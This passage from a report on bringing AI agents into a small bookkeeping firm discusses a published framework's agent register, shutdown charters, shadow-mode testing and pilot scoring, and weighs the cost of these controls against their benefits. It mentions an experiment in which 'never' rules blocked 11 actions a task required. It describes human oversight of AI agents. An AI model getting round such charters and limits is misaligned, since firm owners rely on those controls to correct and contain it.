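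Koch and Wellbrock's Agentic AI Integration Framework for small and medium-sized companies (AIF-SMC) is closer to what the bookkeeping firm needs. It includes a register of agents, a one-page charter for each agent that lists forbidden actions and how to shut it down, and a 90-day plan for introducing the first one. From day 46 to day 70, the agent runs in "shadow mode", working on real or realistic cases without being able to affect anyone outside. The bookkeeping firm's agent would draft reminders while a bookkeeper went on writing her own.

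Shadow mode is a good idea because the bookkeeper compares the agent's work with her own instead of glancing at it and approving it. At 40 reminders a week, she would make about 143 comparisons in 25 days. If none revealed an error, the rule of three would put the agent's error rate below about 2%, provided she noticed every difference that mattered.

The framework also has a score for choosing which process to automate. The firm rates nine qualities from 1 to 5, including how often the process occurs, how easily someone can verify the result, and how risky it is. It then reverses the risk rating, so that lower risk scores higher, and adds up the ratings. A total of 38 or more makes the process a "strong pilot candidate". A process with the highest possible risk can still qualify, because full marks on everything else bring its total to 41. Koch and Wellbrock separately advise against starting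 with salary decisions or large automatic payments, and an owner should apply that advice before scoring any process.

Their "minimal" set of controls has 14 items, and their chart of responsibilities includes a business owner, an IT owner, a security owner and a head of training. In the bookkeeping firm, one man would hold most of these roles.

Neither paper reports a test in a firm. Sarker and colleagues leave a pilot to future work, and Koch and Wellbrock say their framework still needs validation through case studies or expert interviews. An owner can borrow ideas from either, but has no evidence that firms using them have fewer problems.

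### Do the controls cost more than they save?

An owner could reasonably object that he bought an assistant to save time but now has to spend time supervising it. If staff time costs £18 an hour and the supplier charges £60, setting up the register costs £699 and the quarterly reviews cost £312 a year, so the first year costs about £1,000. If the register's only benefit were to prevent a £5,000 loss, it would have to cut the chance of that loss by about 20 percentage points to pay for itself in the first year, and by about six points in each later year. Nobody knows whether a register would reduce the risk by that much.

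Some controls look like better value than others. Checking the payroll changes costs £30 a month and, on the earlier figures, saves £350. Moving the payroll folder to a separate drive takes the supplier perhaps an hour and needs almost no attention afterwards. The value of the paperwork is the least certain, because a register that nobody opens after January takes nearly as much work to set up as one that people use.

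Controls can also cause problems beyond the staff time they take up. In the permission experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. An agent limited to ten messages a day may leave a client waiting for his money, and a clerk who finds the firm's chatbot too restricted may go back to using her own.

Firms already spend unrecorded time correcting AI's mistakes. Zapier (2026) surveyed more than 1,100 Americans who use AI in large companies, and they reported spending an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing its output. Over a 46-week working year, that comes to 207 hours each, about nine times as long as it takes to set up the register. The figure is self-reported, comes from a company with a product to sell, and may not apply to a small firm. It also doesn't mean that AI wastes time overall, since 92% of respondents said it made them more productive.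 Koch and Wellbrock recommend measuring correction time, which the bookkeeping firm could do by having everyone note it down for a week.

The firm needs some of this information anyway, for its clients, its insurer and anyone who complains about their data. If an owner already has to list the tools used in payroll, deciding what each one is allowed to do takes little extra work.

The objection is strongest for firms that use AI lightly. If five people only use a chatbot to reword letters, they could manage with a note on the wall that names the chatbot, forbids entering client data and sets a review date, which would take ten minutes to write. They would need the longer version once somebody connected the chatbot to their email.
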